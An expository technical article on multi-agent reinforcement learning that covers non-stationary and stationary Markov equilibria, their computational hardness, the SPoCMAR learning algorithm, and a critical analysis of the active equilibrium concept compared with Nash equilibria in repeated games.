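A non-stationary Markov policy is a sequence $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ in which $\pi_h$ gives a distribution over joint actions for each state at step $h$. These distributions can change from step to step. The sequence is an $\epsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can raise their expected value by more than $\epsilon$ by using a policy of their own instead of following the recommendations.

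Policies that change over time arise in games with a last step $H$. At that step, each state is a one-shot game, and linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of it. The players' payoffs in that equilibrium become the state's values at step $H$. At step $H-1$, each state is a one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate rewards plus the expected values of the next state. Continuing back to step 1 takes one linear program per state and step. The policies usually depend on the step because the same action can be worth more with ten steps to go than with one.

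A discounted game has no last step, but its distant future carries little weight. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discounted sum is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that values lie in the same range. Everything after step $H$ then contributes at most $\gamma^H$ to a player's value. Setting

$$H=\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

With discount factor $\gamma<1$, rewards after step $H$ contribute at most $\epsilon$ to the return if $H$ is large enough. For $\epsilon=0.01$, $H=19$ is enough if $\gamma=0.75$, and $H=461$ if $\gamma=0.99$. The players can solve the game truncated at step $H$ by backward induction and then act arbitrarily, such as uniformly at random, since no deviation after step $H$ can gain more than $2\epsilon$.

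### Why stationary equilibria are harder

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that stationary coarse correlated equilibria of Markov games are PPAD-hard to find, even approximately and even when the rules of the game are fully known. In one-shot games, by contrast, coarse correlated equilibria are easy to compute. The hardness result holds even for games with two players, a discount factor of 1/2, and one player controlling each state. Since only one player acts at a time in these games, there is nothing to correlate, so Nash and coarse correlated equilibria coincide.

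The result has several versions, which differ in where the equilibrium condition must hold and how much error they allow. If no player may gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating from any state, the problem is PPAD-hard for some constant $\epsilon>0$. A weaker condition limits only the expected gain from a random initial state, and the problem is then PPAD-hard if the permitted error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of states. To prove hardness for a constant error under this weaker condition, Daskalakis and colleagues had to assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

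All the proofs start from generalized circuits. A generalized circuit has nodes with values between 0 and 1, and each node is the output of a gate with at most two inputs. For example, a comparison gate must output nearly 1 if its first input is clearly smaller than its second, and nearly 0 if it is clearly larger. The task is to find values that approximately satisfy the gates. The gates may form loops, so a node's value can depend on itself. An algorithm therefore can't always work out the values one after another, because they all have to fit together at once.

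Daskalakis and colleagues turned each gate into a few game states. The player who controls a state chooses between two actions, and the probability of choosing one of them represents the node's value. The rewards and transitions ensure that the gate is approximately satisfied whenever the players are in equilibrium. This construction would complete the proof if every state had its own player. But with only two players, one player's rewards from different gates can conflict, so the proof first rewrites the circuit to avoid this.

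The proof relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture because an equilibrium that holds only on average can fail in some states. If the average error is constant, a constant fraction of the gates can fail, so the proof needs circuits that are hard to satisfy even when those failures are allowed. The conjecture is that such circuits exist. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) formulates it as the claim that, for some constants $\tau$ and $\delta$, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy a $1-\delta$ fraction of the gates to within $\tau$.

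An unreleased OpenAI model proved the conjecture in September 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the result as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD, meaning that the circuits are only slightly larger than the problems they encode. The constant-error version of the hardness result therefore no longer depends on an open conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) cites the proof but still presents a theorem of its own, about a market for assigning goods without money, as conditional on the conjecture.

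*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for solving the circuits at tolerances of 1/6 and above, and shows that some versions of the problem become easy once a large enough fraction of gates may fail. The corresponding limits for stationary equilibria are less clear, since Daskalakis and colleagues prove only that finding an approximate equilibrium is hard for some positive constant error.

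Letting policies change over time removes the obstacle because the players' choices no longer depend on each other in a circle. In the two-state game, player 1's best choice today depends on what player 2 will do tomorrow, which depends on what player 1 will do the day after. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities every day, so the two players' probabilities must solve a system of equations together. If policies can differ by day, each choice depends only on later ones, and backward induction can compute them in order from last to first. With a discount factor of 1/2, as in the hard games, less than a thousandth of the total weight falls after the first ten steps.

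When players move simultaneously, Nash equilibria can be hard to compute even if policies may change over time, because backward induction must find a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game in every state. Deng and colleagues proved, assuming PPAD-ETH, that for payoffs between 0 and 1 and any permitted error below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm always finds an equilibrium within that error. The non-stationary approach is efficient in general because it combines time dependence with coarse correlation.

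### Learning a non-stationary equilibrium

Backward induction requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities. Learning these by playing is difficult because some states may be hard to reach and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with five actions each have 50 individual actions in total but 9,765,625 joint actions. Earlier algorithms either needed exponentially many samples or produced policies that depend on the whole history.

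Daskalakis and colleagues avoided both with an algorithm called SPoCMAR. Each player runs a separate no-regret learner for every step and state. These are bandit learners, meaning that they see only the payoff of the action taken. The algorithm also keeps a list of the step–state pairs that the players know how to reach, along with a policy for reaching each one. The list starts empty, and the algorithm proceeds in stages:

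1. It works backwards from step $H$ to step 1. At each step $h$, every player starts a fresh bandit learner in every state.
2. The players run many episodes. They follow one of the stored policies, or choose at random, for the first $h-1$ steps, and then let their bandit learners choose at step $h$.
3. If the state they reached is on the list for that step, each learner receives the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Otherwise it receives the highest total that the remaining steps could possibly provide.
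4. The algorithm records the joint actions chosen in each state. The new policy for step $h$ is to pick one of these records at random and repeat it. The average payoff becomes the estimated value of the state, for use at step $h-1$.
5. After reaching step 1, the players try out the complete policy and count how often they visit each state at each step. If they often reach a pair that was not on the list, they add it, store the policy, and begin another stage. If not, the algorithm stops and returns the policy.

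Step 4 yields an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium of each one-shot game because all the learners have low regret. No one has to estimate the payoff of every joint action. Each stage except the last adds at least one pair to the list, so a game with $S$ states has at most $HS+1$ stages.

The algorithm can safely stop because the generous payoffs in step 3 define an imaginary game in which every unexplored pair leads to the maximum reward. The final policy is an approximate equilibrium of that game. It rarely reaches an unexplored pair, so it earns nearly the same in the real game. A deviation can earn no more in the real game than in the imaginary one, where it could gain little.

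For games with $H$ steps, the number of episodes is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^{10}S^3\max_i A_i}{\epsilon^3},$$

times logarithmic factors, where $A_i$ is the number of actions of player $i$. The bound depends on the largest individual action set instead of the product of all of them. The tenth power of $H$ makes it enormous in practice, even for short games, so the theorem mainly establishes that polynomial-time learning is possible. The players can run the algorithm without a central controller, but they need a common source of random numbers, because in step 4 they must all pick the same record.

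### Independent learning and sparse equilibria

In a one-shot game, each player can run a no-regret algorithm alone, without shared random numbers. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) proved in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that no efficient algorithm achieves this for Markov games in general, even when all the players use it.

Low regret is harder to achieve in Markov games because the best alternative in hindsight may depend on history. Suppose each episode consists of ten rounds of matching pennies, and the column player shows all heads in half of the episodes and all tails in the other half. Any row player who ignores history averages 0, but one who copies the column player's first coin wins the other nine rounds. The best response to the mixture of episodes therefore depends on history, even though the column player's policy in each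 episode ignores it. Efficient algorithms exist if regret is measured only against Markov policies, which cannot exploit such patterns.

Foster and colleagues proved three lower bounds against the full set of deviations:

| Players | Policies the algorithm may use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Markov | No polynomial-time algorithm unless PPAD problems have one |
| Three | Any, including history-dependent | No polynomial-time algorithm unless PPAD problems have a randomised one |
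| $m$, in an unknown game | Any | The number of episodes must grow exponentially with $m$ |

The first two apply even if the algorithm knows the game, and all three apply even if one program controls every player. The third does not depend on any unproven assumption.

The proofs concern sparse equilibria, which are coarse correlated equilibria that mix a small number of product policies (policies under which the players randomise independently). Players who learn independently use a product policy in each episode. If they all have low regret after polynomially many episodes, playing the policy from a randomly chosen episode gives a sparse equilibrium. Proving that sparse equilibria are hard to find therefore proves that low regret is hard for these players to achieve.

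Foster and colleagues showed this by building a Markov game from an arbitrary two-player one-shot game, so that any sparse equilibrium of the Markov game yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The argument is similar to the matching pennies example. When the mixture contains only a few product policies, a player can watch the early rounds and soon predict the opponent's play about as well as if they knew which policy was in use. The opponent's randomness is then independent of the player's own, as in a Nash equilibrium. If play were far from Nash, the player could profit from the prediction, and the mixture would not be an equilibrium.

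This result does not apply to SPoCMAR because its output is not sparse. The players draw a new record at each step, so their earlier actions give no information about the next draw. Writing the output as a mixture of product policies could require a separate component for every combination of records, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. The algorithm finds an equilibrium, but it does not give the players low regret while they are learning it.

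### Policies fixed in advance

In both cyclic and non-stationary Markov equilibria, the players fix their whole sequence of policies before play begins. A deviation can change the next state but not the policies that the others will use there. If player 1 in the two-state game sends at stage 3 instead of stage 4, player 2 still follows the policy for stage 4 and sends straight back. Because the others' policies depend only on the current state and stage, some Markov policy is a best response for the deviating player even among policies that use the full history, as Daskalakis and colleagues note.

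The restriction is clearest in repeated games, which have only one state. Nothing a player does now can affect future play, so every stage of a cyclic equilibrium must be an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Players can still coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky by alternating between the two concerts, which gives each an average of 1.5 without a coin toss. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, they must defect in every round because no one will reward cooperation later. In the Stackelberg game, they must play (Down, Left) in every round, so the row player cannot use Up to teach the column player to choose Right. Active equilibrium, which its proponents present as a generalisation of these concepts, allows for this kind of influence by including the players' update rules.

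## The active Markov game and the definition of active equilibrium

*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (NeurIPS 2022) introduced the active Markov game, which extends the ordinary Markov game with a description of how each agent learns. Policies in an active Markov game change in response to what happens in the game, whereas in a cyclic or non-stationary equilibrium they change on a timetable that no player's actions can alter.

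### The game and its update rules

An active Markov game has seven components:

$$\langle I,\,S,\,A,\,T,\,R,\,\Theta,\,U\rangle.$$

The first five make up an ordinary Markov game, and the last two describe the learners. The right-hand column of the table gives an example based on Bach or Stravinsky, in which the column player gives way if the row player is persistent enough.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
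|---|---|---|
| $I$ | The agents | The row and column players |
| $S$ | The states | A single state |
| $A$ | The joint actions | The four combinations of concerts |
| $T$ | The transition probabilities | The state never changes |
| $R$ | The reward functions | The payoffs of Bach or Stravinsky |
| $\Theta$ | The possible policy parameters | Row: the probability of Bach. Column: a counter from 0 to $m$ |
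| $U$ | The update rules | Row: no change. Column: count the row player's choices of Bach |

Policy parameters are the numbers that determine an agent's policy, such as a table of Q-values or the weights of a neural network. In the example, the column player chooses Stravinsky while the counter is below $m$ and Bach once it reaches $m$. The counter goes up by one, up to a maximum of $m$, whenever the row player chooses Bach, and resets to 0 whenever the row player chooses Stravinsky.

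Each step $t$ has three parts:

1. Every agent $i$ draws an action from its current policy, $a_{i,t}\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid s_t;\theta_{i,t})$.
2. The joint action $a_t$ determines the rewards, $r_{i,t}=R_i(s_t,a_t)$, and the probabilities of the next state, $s_{t+1}$.
3. Every agent updates its parameters, $\theta_{i,t+1}\sim U_i(\cdot\mid\theta_{i,t},\tau_{i,t})$, where $\tau_{i,t}=(s_t,a_t,r_{i,t},s_{t+1})$ is its latest experience.

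An agent can influence another agent's parameters only indirectly, through its actions. Its action is part of $a_t$, which appears in everyone's experience, and it also affects the others' rewards and the next state. What agent $i$ does now therefore affects the policies it will face later, through the third part of the step. In the example, choosing Bach earns the row player nothing at first but moves the column player's counter one step closer to $m$.

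### Where play settles

The current state and parameters contain everything needed to work out the probabilities for the next step. Together they form a Markov chain, a random process whose next position depends only on its present one. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of all agents and $\tau$ for their experiences, the chain moves from $(s,\theta)$ to $(s',\theta')$ with probability

$$P(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s;\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a)\,U(\theta'\mid\theta,\tau).$$

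*Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games* (2025) similarly describes learners by combining their parameters into one vector with a single update function.

If the numbers of states and parameter settings are finite, the chain eventually enters a set of combinations that it never leaves. It keeps revisiting all of them, sometimes in a regular rhythm. The stationary $k$-periodic distribution describes this settled behaviour:

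$$\mu_k(s,\theta\mid s_0,\theta_0,\ell)=\Pr(s_t=s,\ \theta_t=\theta\mid s_0,\theta_0,\ell),\qquad \ell=t \bmod k.$$

This is the probability of finding the game in state $s$ with parameters $\theta$ at phase $\ell$ of a cycle of length $k$, given where play started. Averaged over a whole cycle, the distribution stays the same when play moves one step forward:

$$\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\mu_k(s',\theta'\mid s_0,\theta_0,\ell+1)=\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{s,\theta}\mu_k(s,\theta\mid s_0,\theta_0,\ell)\,P(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta).$$

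Suppose $m=3$ in the example. If the row player always chooses Bach, the counter rises to 3 and stays there, so $k=1$ and all the probability is on one combination. If the row player alternates between Bach and Stravinsky, the counter alternates between 0 and 1, so $k=2$. The column player then never switches, and the row player averages 0.5 per round, less than it would get by always choosing Stravinsky.

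### Average reward and active equilibrium

Each agent's objective is its long-run average reward,

$$\rho_i(s,\theta,U)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}R_i(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where play starts in state $s$ with parameters $\theta$ and all agents follow the update rules $U$. Rewards from before play settles make no difference in the limit, so the same quantity is an average over the periodic distribution:

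$$\rho_i(s,\theta,U)=\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{s',\theta'}\mu_k(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,\ell)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s';\theta')\,R_i(s',a).$$

An active equilibrium consists of starting parameters $\theta^*$ and update rules $U^*$ such that, for every agent $i$, every starting state $s$, and every alternative $\theta_i$ and $U_i$ available to that agent,

$$\rho_i(s,\theta_i^*,\theta_{-i}^*,U_i^*,U_{-i}^*)\ \ge\ \rho_i(s,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}^*,U_i,U_{-i}^*).$$

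In an active equilibrium, no agent can raise its long-run average reward by starting with a different policy, learning differently, or both. The definition holds the other agents' starting parameters and update rules fixed, but their later policies can change in response to the deviation.

In the example, the players are in an active equilibrium if the row player always chooses Bach and the column player uses the counting rule. The row player averages 2, the highest payoff in the game. The column player averages 1 and cannot do better against someone who always chooses Bach. If the row player instead always chooses Stravinsky against the same counting rule, the pair is not an equilibrium, because the row player averages 1 and could average 2 by always choosing Bach. But if the column player also always chooses Stravinsky and never updates, the row player gains nothing by switching to Bach,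 so the two fixed policies form an active equilibrium.

Whether a pair of update rules passes the test also depends on which alternative rules are available. A pair may pass when the only alternatives are Q-learning with different settings, but fail when an agent can choose any rule. The follow-up paper *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that this generality has a drawback, because agents must search over ways of learning as well as policies.

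One agent maximising its average reward is not enough to produce an equilibrium. The other agents may use poor update rules that they would want to change, and the agent that exploits them may earn more than it would in any equilibrium.

### Holding out in Bach or Stravinsky

The choice of average reward over discounted reward decides whether a long wait is worthwhile. The row player can give in and earn 1 in every round, or hold out for $m$ rounds, earn 0 in each of them, and then earn 2 per round. With discount factor $\gamma$, the totals are

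$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for giving in}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2\gamma^m}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for holding out.}$$

Holding out is better if $\gamma^m>\tfrac12$. With $\gamma=0.9$, giving in is worth 10. Holding out is worth about 10.6 if the wait is six rounds and 9.6 if it is seven, so six rounds is the longest wait for which holding out is better. This maximum rises to 68 rounds with $\gamma=0.99$ and 692 with $\gamma=0.999$. Under the long-run average, holding out is worth 2 and giving in is worth 1 for every finite $m$.

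A real learner can easily take longer than six rounds to switch. For example, a single-state Q-learner with learning rate 0.5 and discount factor 0.9, the settings of the opponent in the paper's Bach or Stravinsky experiment, can take 14. This assumes that its estimates start at the value of meeting the row player at the same concert forever, which is 20 for Stravinsky and 10 for Bach, and ignores its occasional random exploration. Each time the learner goes to Stravinsky alone, its estimate for Stravinsky falls by 5%. After 14 such rounds the estimate is about 9.8, which is below the estimate for Bach, so the learner switches. A row player with discount factor 0.9 would have given in, while one with discount factor 0.99 would have held out.

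The long-run average ignores what the row player loses by waiting. Over $N$ rounds, holding out earns $2(N-m)$ and giving in earns $N$, so holding out is better only if the game lasts more than $2m$ rounds. If $m$ is 1,000, the row player is behind until round 2,000, and the average does not reach 1.98 until round 100,000. If instead the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the calculation is the same as with a discount factor of 0.9, and holding out is better only if $m$ is at most six.

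If the row player does not know $m$, there is never a round in which giving in is clearly better, because holding out for one more round does not change the long-run average. But if the learner never switches, a row player who keeps holding out earns 0 in every round instead of 1.

*Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its objective treats all update rules with the same eventual behaviour as equally good, however slowly they get there. Its practical algorithm therefore also uses the differential value, which adds up the gaps between each reward and the long-run average. For a player who successfully holds out for $m$ rounds, this value is $-2m$. A wait of 10 rounds scores −20 and a wait of 1,000 rounds scores −2,000, even though both lead to an average of 2. The differential value therefore favours the shorter wait, but it is not part of the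 definition of active equilibrium.

### Dependence on the starting point

The limit can depend on where learning starts. If the Q-learner's estimate for Bach had started at 0 instead of 10, its estimate for Stravinsky would have shrunk towards 0 without falling below it. Without exploration, the learner would never have switched.

The paper demonstrates the problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a Q-learner. For each set of initial Q-values, it calculates the highest average reward the agent can reach. If the Q-learner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest estimated value, some initial Q-values let the agent do well, while others limit it to −2, the payoff from mutual defection.

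A single-state Q-learner with discount factor 0.9 shows how this can happen. Mutual defection forever is worth −20 to the learner. Suppose its estimates start at 0 for defecting and −25 for cooperating. The estimate for defecting never falls below −20, whatever the other agent does, so the learner never cooperates and the other agent can do no better than −2 per round. If the estimate for cooperating starts at −15 instead, the other agent can defect until the estimate for defecting drops below −15. The learner then cooperates, and if the other agent does too, both can keep cooperating and earn −1 per round.

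Initial values can also matter when both players are learning. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies a Q-learner that plays against itself without exploring and starts out always defecting. If its initial Q-values are optimistic enough, it learns the Pavlov strategy instead, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same choice.

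### Adding noise and letting it vanish

To remove this dependence, the paper adds a small amount of noise $\epsilon$ to the update rules and considers what happens as the noise goes to zero. The noise must make it possible to get from any parameter setting to any other in finitely many steps, and the states of the game must be connected in the same sense. How much of the starting point still matters then depends on whose updates are noisy:

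| Noise in | Limiting distribution | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's updates | $\mu_k(s,\theta\mid s_0,\theta_0,\ell)$ | The initial state and everyone's initial parameters |
| Agent $i$'s updates only | $\mu_k(s,\theta\mid\theta_{-i,0},\ell)$, called self-stable | The other agents' initial parameters |
| Everyone's updates | $\mu_k(s,\theta\mid\ell)$, called jointly-stable | Neither the initial state nor any initial parameters |

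Proposition 1 of the paper states that the jointly-stable distribution is unique. The proof relies on a result about finite Markov chains from Wicks and Greenwald (2012), *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions*. A recurrent class is a set of positions that the chain keeps revisiting and never leaves. If a chain has only one recurrent class for every positive $\epsilon$, it has a unique long-run distribution for each such $\epsilon$, and these distributions converge as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

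Suppose two learners always end up at one of the two concerts. Leaving Stravinsky takes two ill-timed exploratory actions, which have probability $\epsilon^2$ in any step, while leaving Bach takes three, with probability $\epsilon^3$. Without noise, the players stay forever at whichever concert they reach first. With noise, they spend a share

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{\epsilon^2+\epsilon^3}=\frac{1}{1+\epsilon}$$

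of their time at Bach, wherever they started. This share is 99% for $\epsilon=0.01$ and approaches 100% as the noise vanishes.

The order of the limits matters here. Wicks and Greenwald's result lets the chain run forever at each noise level before reducing the noise. In the active Markov game the noise falls while the agents are learning, and it can fall too quickly. The paper says that a standard condition on exploration, called GLIE (greedy in the limit with infinite exploration), is enough to produce the jointly-stable distribution. GLIE requires agents to try every action in every state infinitely often while their policies become greedy in the limit. An exploration probability of $1/t$ at step $t$ can meet this condition. But if the players are at Stravinsky at step 100, the expected number of times that two ill-timed actions coincide after that is

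$$\sum_{t=101}^{\infty}\frac1{t^2}\approx 0.01,$$

so they have about a 99% chance of staying there forever. Their starting point can still decide the outcome even though they never stop exploring. Exploration that fell as $1/\sqrt t$ would be slow enough for them to end up at Bach.

The proof also needs a strong reading of its assumption about noise. The states and the parameters can each have one recurrent class while the combined chain has more than one, which the proof wrongly rules out. For example, if the state and a parameter each switch between 0 and 1 at every step, each has one recurrent class. But whether the two are equal never changes, so the combined chain has two. Noise that can move the parameters to any setting in a single step avoids the problem.

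Another gap is that Wicks and Greenwald's theorem covers only finite chains, while Q-values and neural network weights vary continuously. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied two Q-learners that remember the last round of a prisoner's dilemma and explore at a constant rate. They proved that if the learning rates are small enough, play keeps returning to a certain set of strategy pairs, whatever the starting point. They conjectured but did not prove that the long-run share of time spent on each pair is unique.

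### What uniqueness leaves open

A unique limit may still be worse for both players than another equilibrium. Wicks and Greenwald discuss a game in which two players choose between keyboard layouts. Both receive 5 if they choose DVORAK, both receive 4 if they choose QWERTY, and both receive nothing if they differ. Earlier work by Peyton Young found that, in two-action coordination games, vanishing noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium under certain assumptions about learning. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action has the higher average payoff against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Here that is DVORAK. But if a player who chose QWERTY while the other chose DVORAK received 3, QWERTY would average 3.5 against such an opponent and DVORAK only 2.5. Vanishing noise would then select QWERTY, although both players would still receive more if they both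 chose DVORAK.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the limit can be either cooperation or defection. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derived a formula that shows how the learning rate and the payoffs determine which outcome players learn. It applies to learners, such as single-state Q-learners, whose experimentation dies out after they have explored enough.

The kind of noise also matters. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analysed agents that test their beliefs about one another and sometimes revise them even after a successful test. An agent with value $V_i$ makes such a revision with probability $\xi^{f_i(V_i)}$, where $\xi$ is a small number and $f_i$ is an increasing function, so satisfied agents explore less. As $\xi$ goes to zero, play concentrates on approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest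 $f_i(V_i)$ among the players. In Bach or Stravinsky, if $f_i(V)=V$ for both players, the lowest value is 1 at either concert (measured per round), so the criterion ranks them equally. If the column player uses $f_i(V)=V/2$ instead, that player abandons Bach more readily, and the lowest value is 0.5 at Bach and 1 at Stravinsky. The criterion then ranks Stravinsky, the column player's favourite, higher.

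Proposition 1 therefore shows only that a given set of update rules, with a given kind of noise, leads to one long-run distribution, not that any set of rules is an active equilibrium. The paper does not prove that an active equilibrium exists or that it is unique, and neither is true in general. The example above has at least two equilibria. Matching pennies has none if each player may only choose between always heads and always tails, with no updating, because the loser would switch. Allowing players to randomise gives matching pennies an equilibrium, but this does not work in every game. The three-player game of Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, where all equilibria are cyclic, would have no active equilibrium if agents could not change their policies over time.

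The paper also claims that the best active equilibria remain available when agents consider only jointly-stable distributions. It supports this claim with a diagram of how the concepts overlap but gives no proof.

### The assumptions behind the definition

The update rules in an active Markov game use only the current parameters and the latest experience. Older experience can still affect learning if the parameters record it, as the counter in the example does. The parameters must therefore include everything that affects future learning, which is usually more than the policy. Meylahn and Schäfer's Q-learners have 256 possible pairs of strategies, but the current pair and the last round are not enough to predict the next pair. A learner whose estimates for two actions are 10 and 9.9 behaves the same way as one whose estimates are 10 and 1, apart from exploration, but is much closer to switching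 actions. An agent trying to steer another learner therefore needs to track or guess quantities that the learner's current behaviour may not reveal.

Influence can also be permanent when a player has a short memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever, needs only two memory states, friendly and hostile. Yet a single defection in the first round determines its behaviour for the rest of the game. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, studied a form of regret that accounts for how opponents would have responded to different play, and showed that without restrictions on memory, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. An agent that must experiment to discover its opponents' update rules may therefore do permanent damage, even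 though an active equilibrium could exist among agents that already know the rules.

The definition also assumes that play settles into a periodic distribution. This always happens with finitely many states and parameter settings, but some simple learners have infinitely many settings. In fictitious play, the parameters are counts of the opponent's past actions, which grow without limit. In the game with Shapley's pattern, the row player alternates between earning 2 and earning 1, for longer and longer stretches. The player's running average therefore keeps moving between about 1.28 and 1.72, so the long-run average reward does not exist. The paper describes behaviour that never repeats as the case $k\to\infty$, but its formula for the average reward has no value here. One could use the lowest or highest value that the average keeps returning to, but the two choices could rank update rules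 differently.

Finally, the agents care only about the long run. In *a far sighted approach to machine learning*, a news article from his laboratory, MIT LIDS, lead author Dong-Ki Kim said that "the challenge was thinking about infinity" and that making the method work in practice required some assumptions. The time it takes to reach the long run depends on the learners. Meylahn and Schäfer ran each of their simulations for 200 million rounds from ten sets of initial Q-values. For some combinations of low learning and exploration rates, the share of time spent on each strategy still depended on the initial values after all those rounds. If two pricing programs updated once a minute, 200 million rounds would take about 380 years.

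## Active equilibrium compared with Nash equilibrium in repeated games

Kim and colleagues argue that active equilibrium is a better goal for learning agents than Nash equilibrium. They support this with three two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, Bach or Stravinsky, and a "periodic game" whose payoffs alternate between two tables. In each game, they describe an active equilibrium that is fairer or gives higher payoffs than the Nash equilibria they list. But in all the listed Nash equilibria, players repeat the same policy every round, while in the active equilibria their policies change from round to round. Most of the difference disappears once Nash equilibria can also include strategies that depend on time and past play.

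| Game | Nash equilibria listed | Active equilibrium | Is it also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defect: −2 each | Tit-for-tat: −1 each | Yes, if there is no last round |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Always Bach: 2, 1; always Stravinsky: 1, 2; randomising: 2/3 each | Alternating: 1.5 each | Yes |
| Periodic game | Always A or always B: 1.5 each | Switching every round: 2 each | Yes |

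### Checking the three games

Suppose both players use tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the opponent's last move, so there are three basic patterns of play against it. Permanent cooperation earns −1 per round, and permanent defection earns −2 per round in the long run. Alternating between the two earns 0 and −3, for an average of −1.5. Longer patterns combine these three, so no deviation beats cooperation and the pair of strategies is an active equilibrium. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) explain in *Repeated games for multiagent systems* that the pair is also a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game.

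Kim and colleagues avoid the infinitely repeated game because it has infinitely many Nash equilibria, which they consider to make a comparison impossible. They assume a finite number of rounds instead, but then tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players score −10 each, while a player who cooperates nine times and then defects against tit-for-tat scores −9. Kim and colleagues use backward induction, which starts from this last-round defection, to show that Nash players must always defect, but they do not apply the same test to their active equilibrium.

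The claim could still hold if players have limited memory. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes earlier results by Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein on players who are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of memory states. Each state determines the next action, and what happens in the round determines the next state. If the automata have few enough states relative to the length of the game, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when the game has a last round.

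Tit-for-tat shows why. Compared with steady cooperation, a run of $k$ defections followed by a return to cooperation lowers a player's score by $k$ points. A run that lasts until the end of the game changes the score by $2-k$. The only profitable deviation is therefore to defect in the last round and no other. In a ten-round game, a deterministic automaton needs ten states to do this, because it has to count the rounds. If every player has fewer than ten states, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, but Kim and colleagues state no such limit.

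In Bach or Stravinsky, players in the active equilibrium alternate between the two concerts, and each gets an average of 1.5 per round. Players in a cyclic equilibrium can already do this by following a fixed schedule, even when they know which round is last. Alternating is fairer than always attending the same concert, but the total is 3 per round either way, and the player who prefers that concert is worse off.

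In the periodic game, both players receive 2 in odd rounds if they both choose A and 1 if they both choose B. These payoffs are reversed in even rounds, and different choices always pay nothing. The paper gives 2/3 as the average payoff when both players stick to A or both stick to B, but they would earn 2 and 1 in alternate rounds, which averages 1.5. Players who switch letters every round can average 2. A fixed schedule of A in odd rounds and B in even rounds also averages 2, and it is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can get more than 2 in any round.

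Even a stationary policy can achieve this. Rewards in a Markov game depend only on the current state and actions, so the state has to record whether the round is odd or even. A policy that always chooses A in one state and B in the other is stationary and earns 2 in every round.

The paper's printed starting point also doesn't match its tables. Both players choose A at time 0, an even round, and then both choose B in an odd round. They earn 1 per round, less than if they never switched. This is still an active equilibrium, because each player switches regardless of what the other does, and a player who deviated would get 0 instead of 1.

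### A Nash equilibrium between update rules

An active equilibrium is itself a Nash equilibrium, but of a larger game. Each player in the larger game makes one choice before play begins, a starting policy together with an update rule. The payoff is the long-run average reward that results. Suppose that the players of the prisoner's dilemma have only three choices:

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
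|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Always defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Tit-for-tat | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

This table has two Nash equilibria without randomisation, one in which both players use tit-for-tat and one in which both always defect. These are also the two active equilibria when only these three choices are available.

A starting policy with an update rule is a finite automaton if the policy's parameters have finitely many settings. The current parameters $\theta_i$ are the automaton's memory state, the policy $\pi_i$ gives its action, and the update rule $U_i$ moves it to the next memory state. Conversely, any automaton that reacts to the players' actions can be written as an update rule, because each agent's latest experience includes everyone's actions. Tit-for-tat, for example, has two memory states, one for each action it might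 copy.

An agent facing known automata has an ordinary decision problem. Garrido-Merchán points out that this problem has at most $k^{n-1}$ states if each of the other $n-1$ players has $k$ memory states. When the updates are deterministic, the agent can follow the others' memory by watching their actions, so an automaton of its own can carry out the best response, and more complicated strategies would earn no more. Therefore, if agents may choose any finite automaton, the active equilibria among deterministic automata are exactly the Nash equilibria of the repeated game in which every player uses such an automaton.

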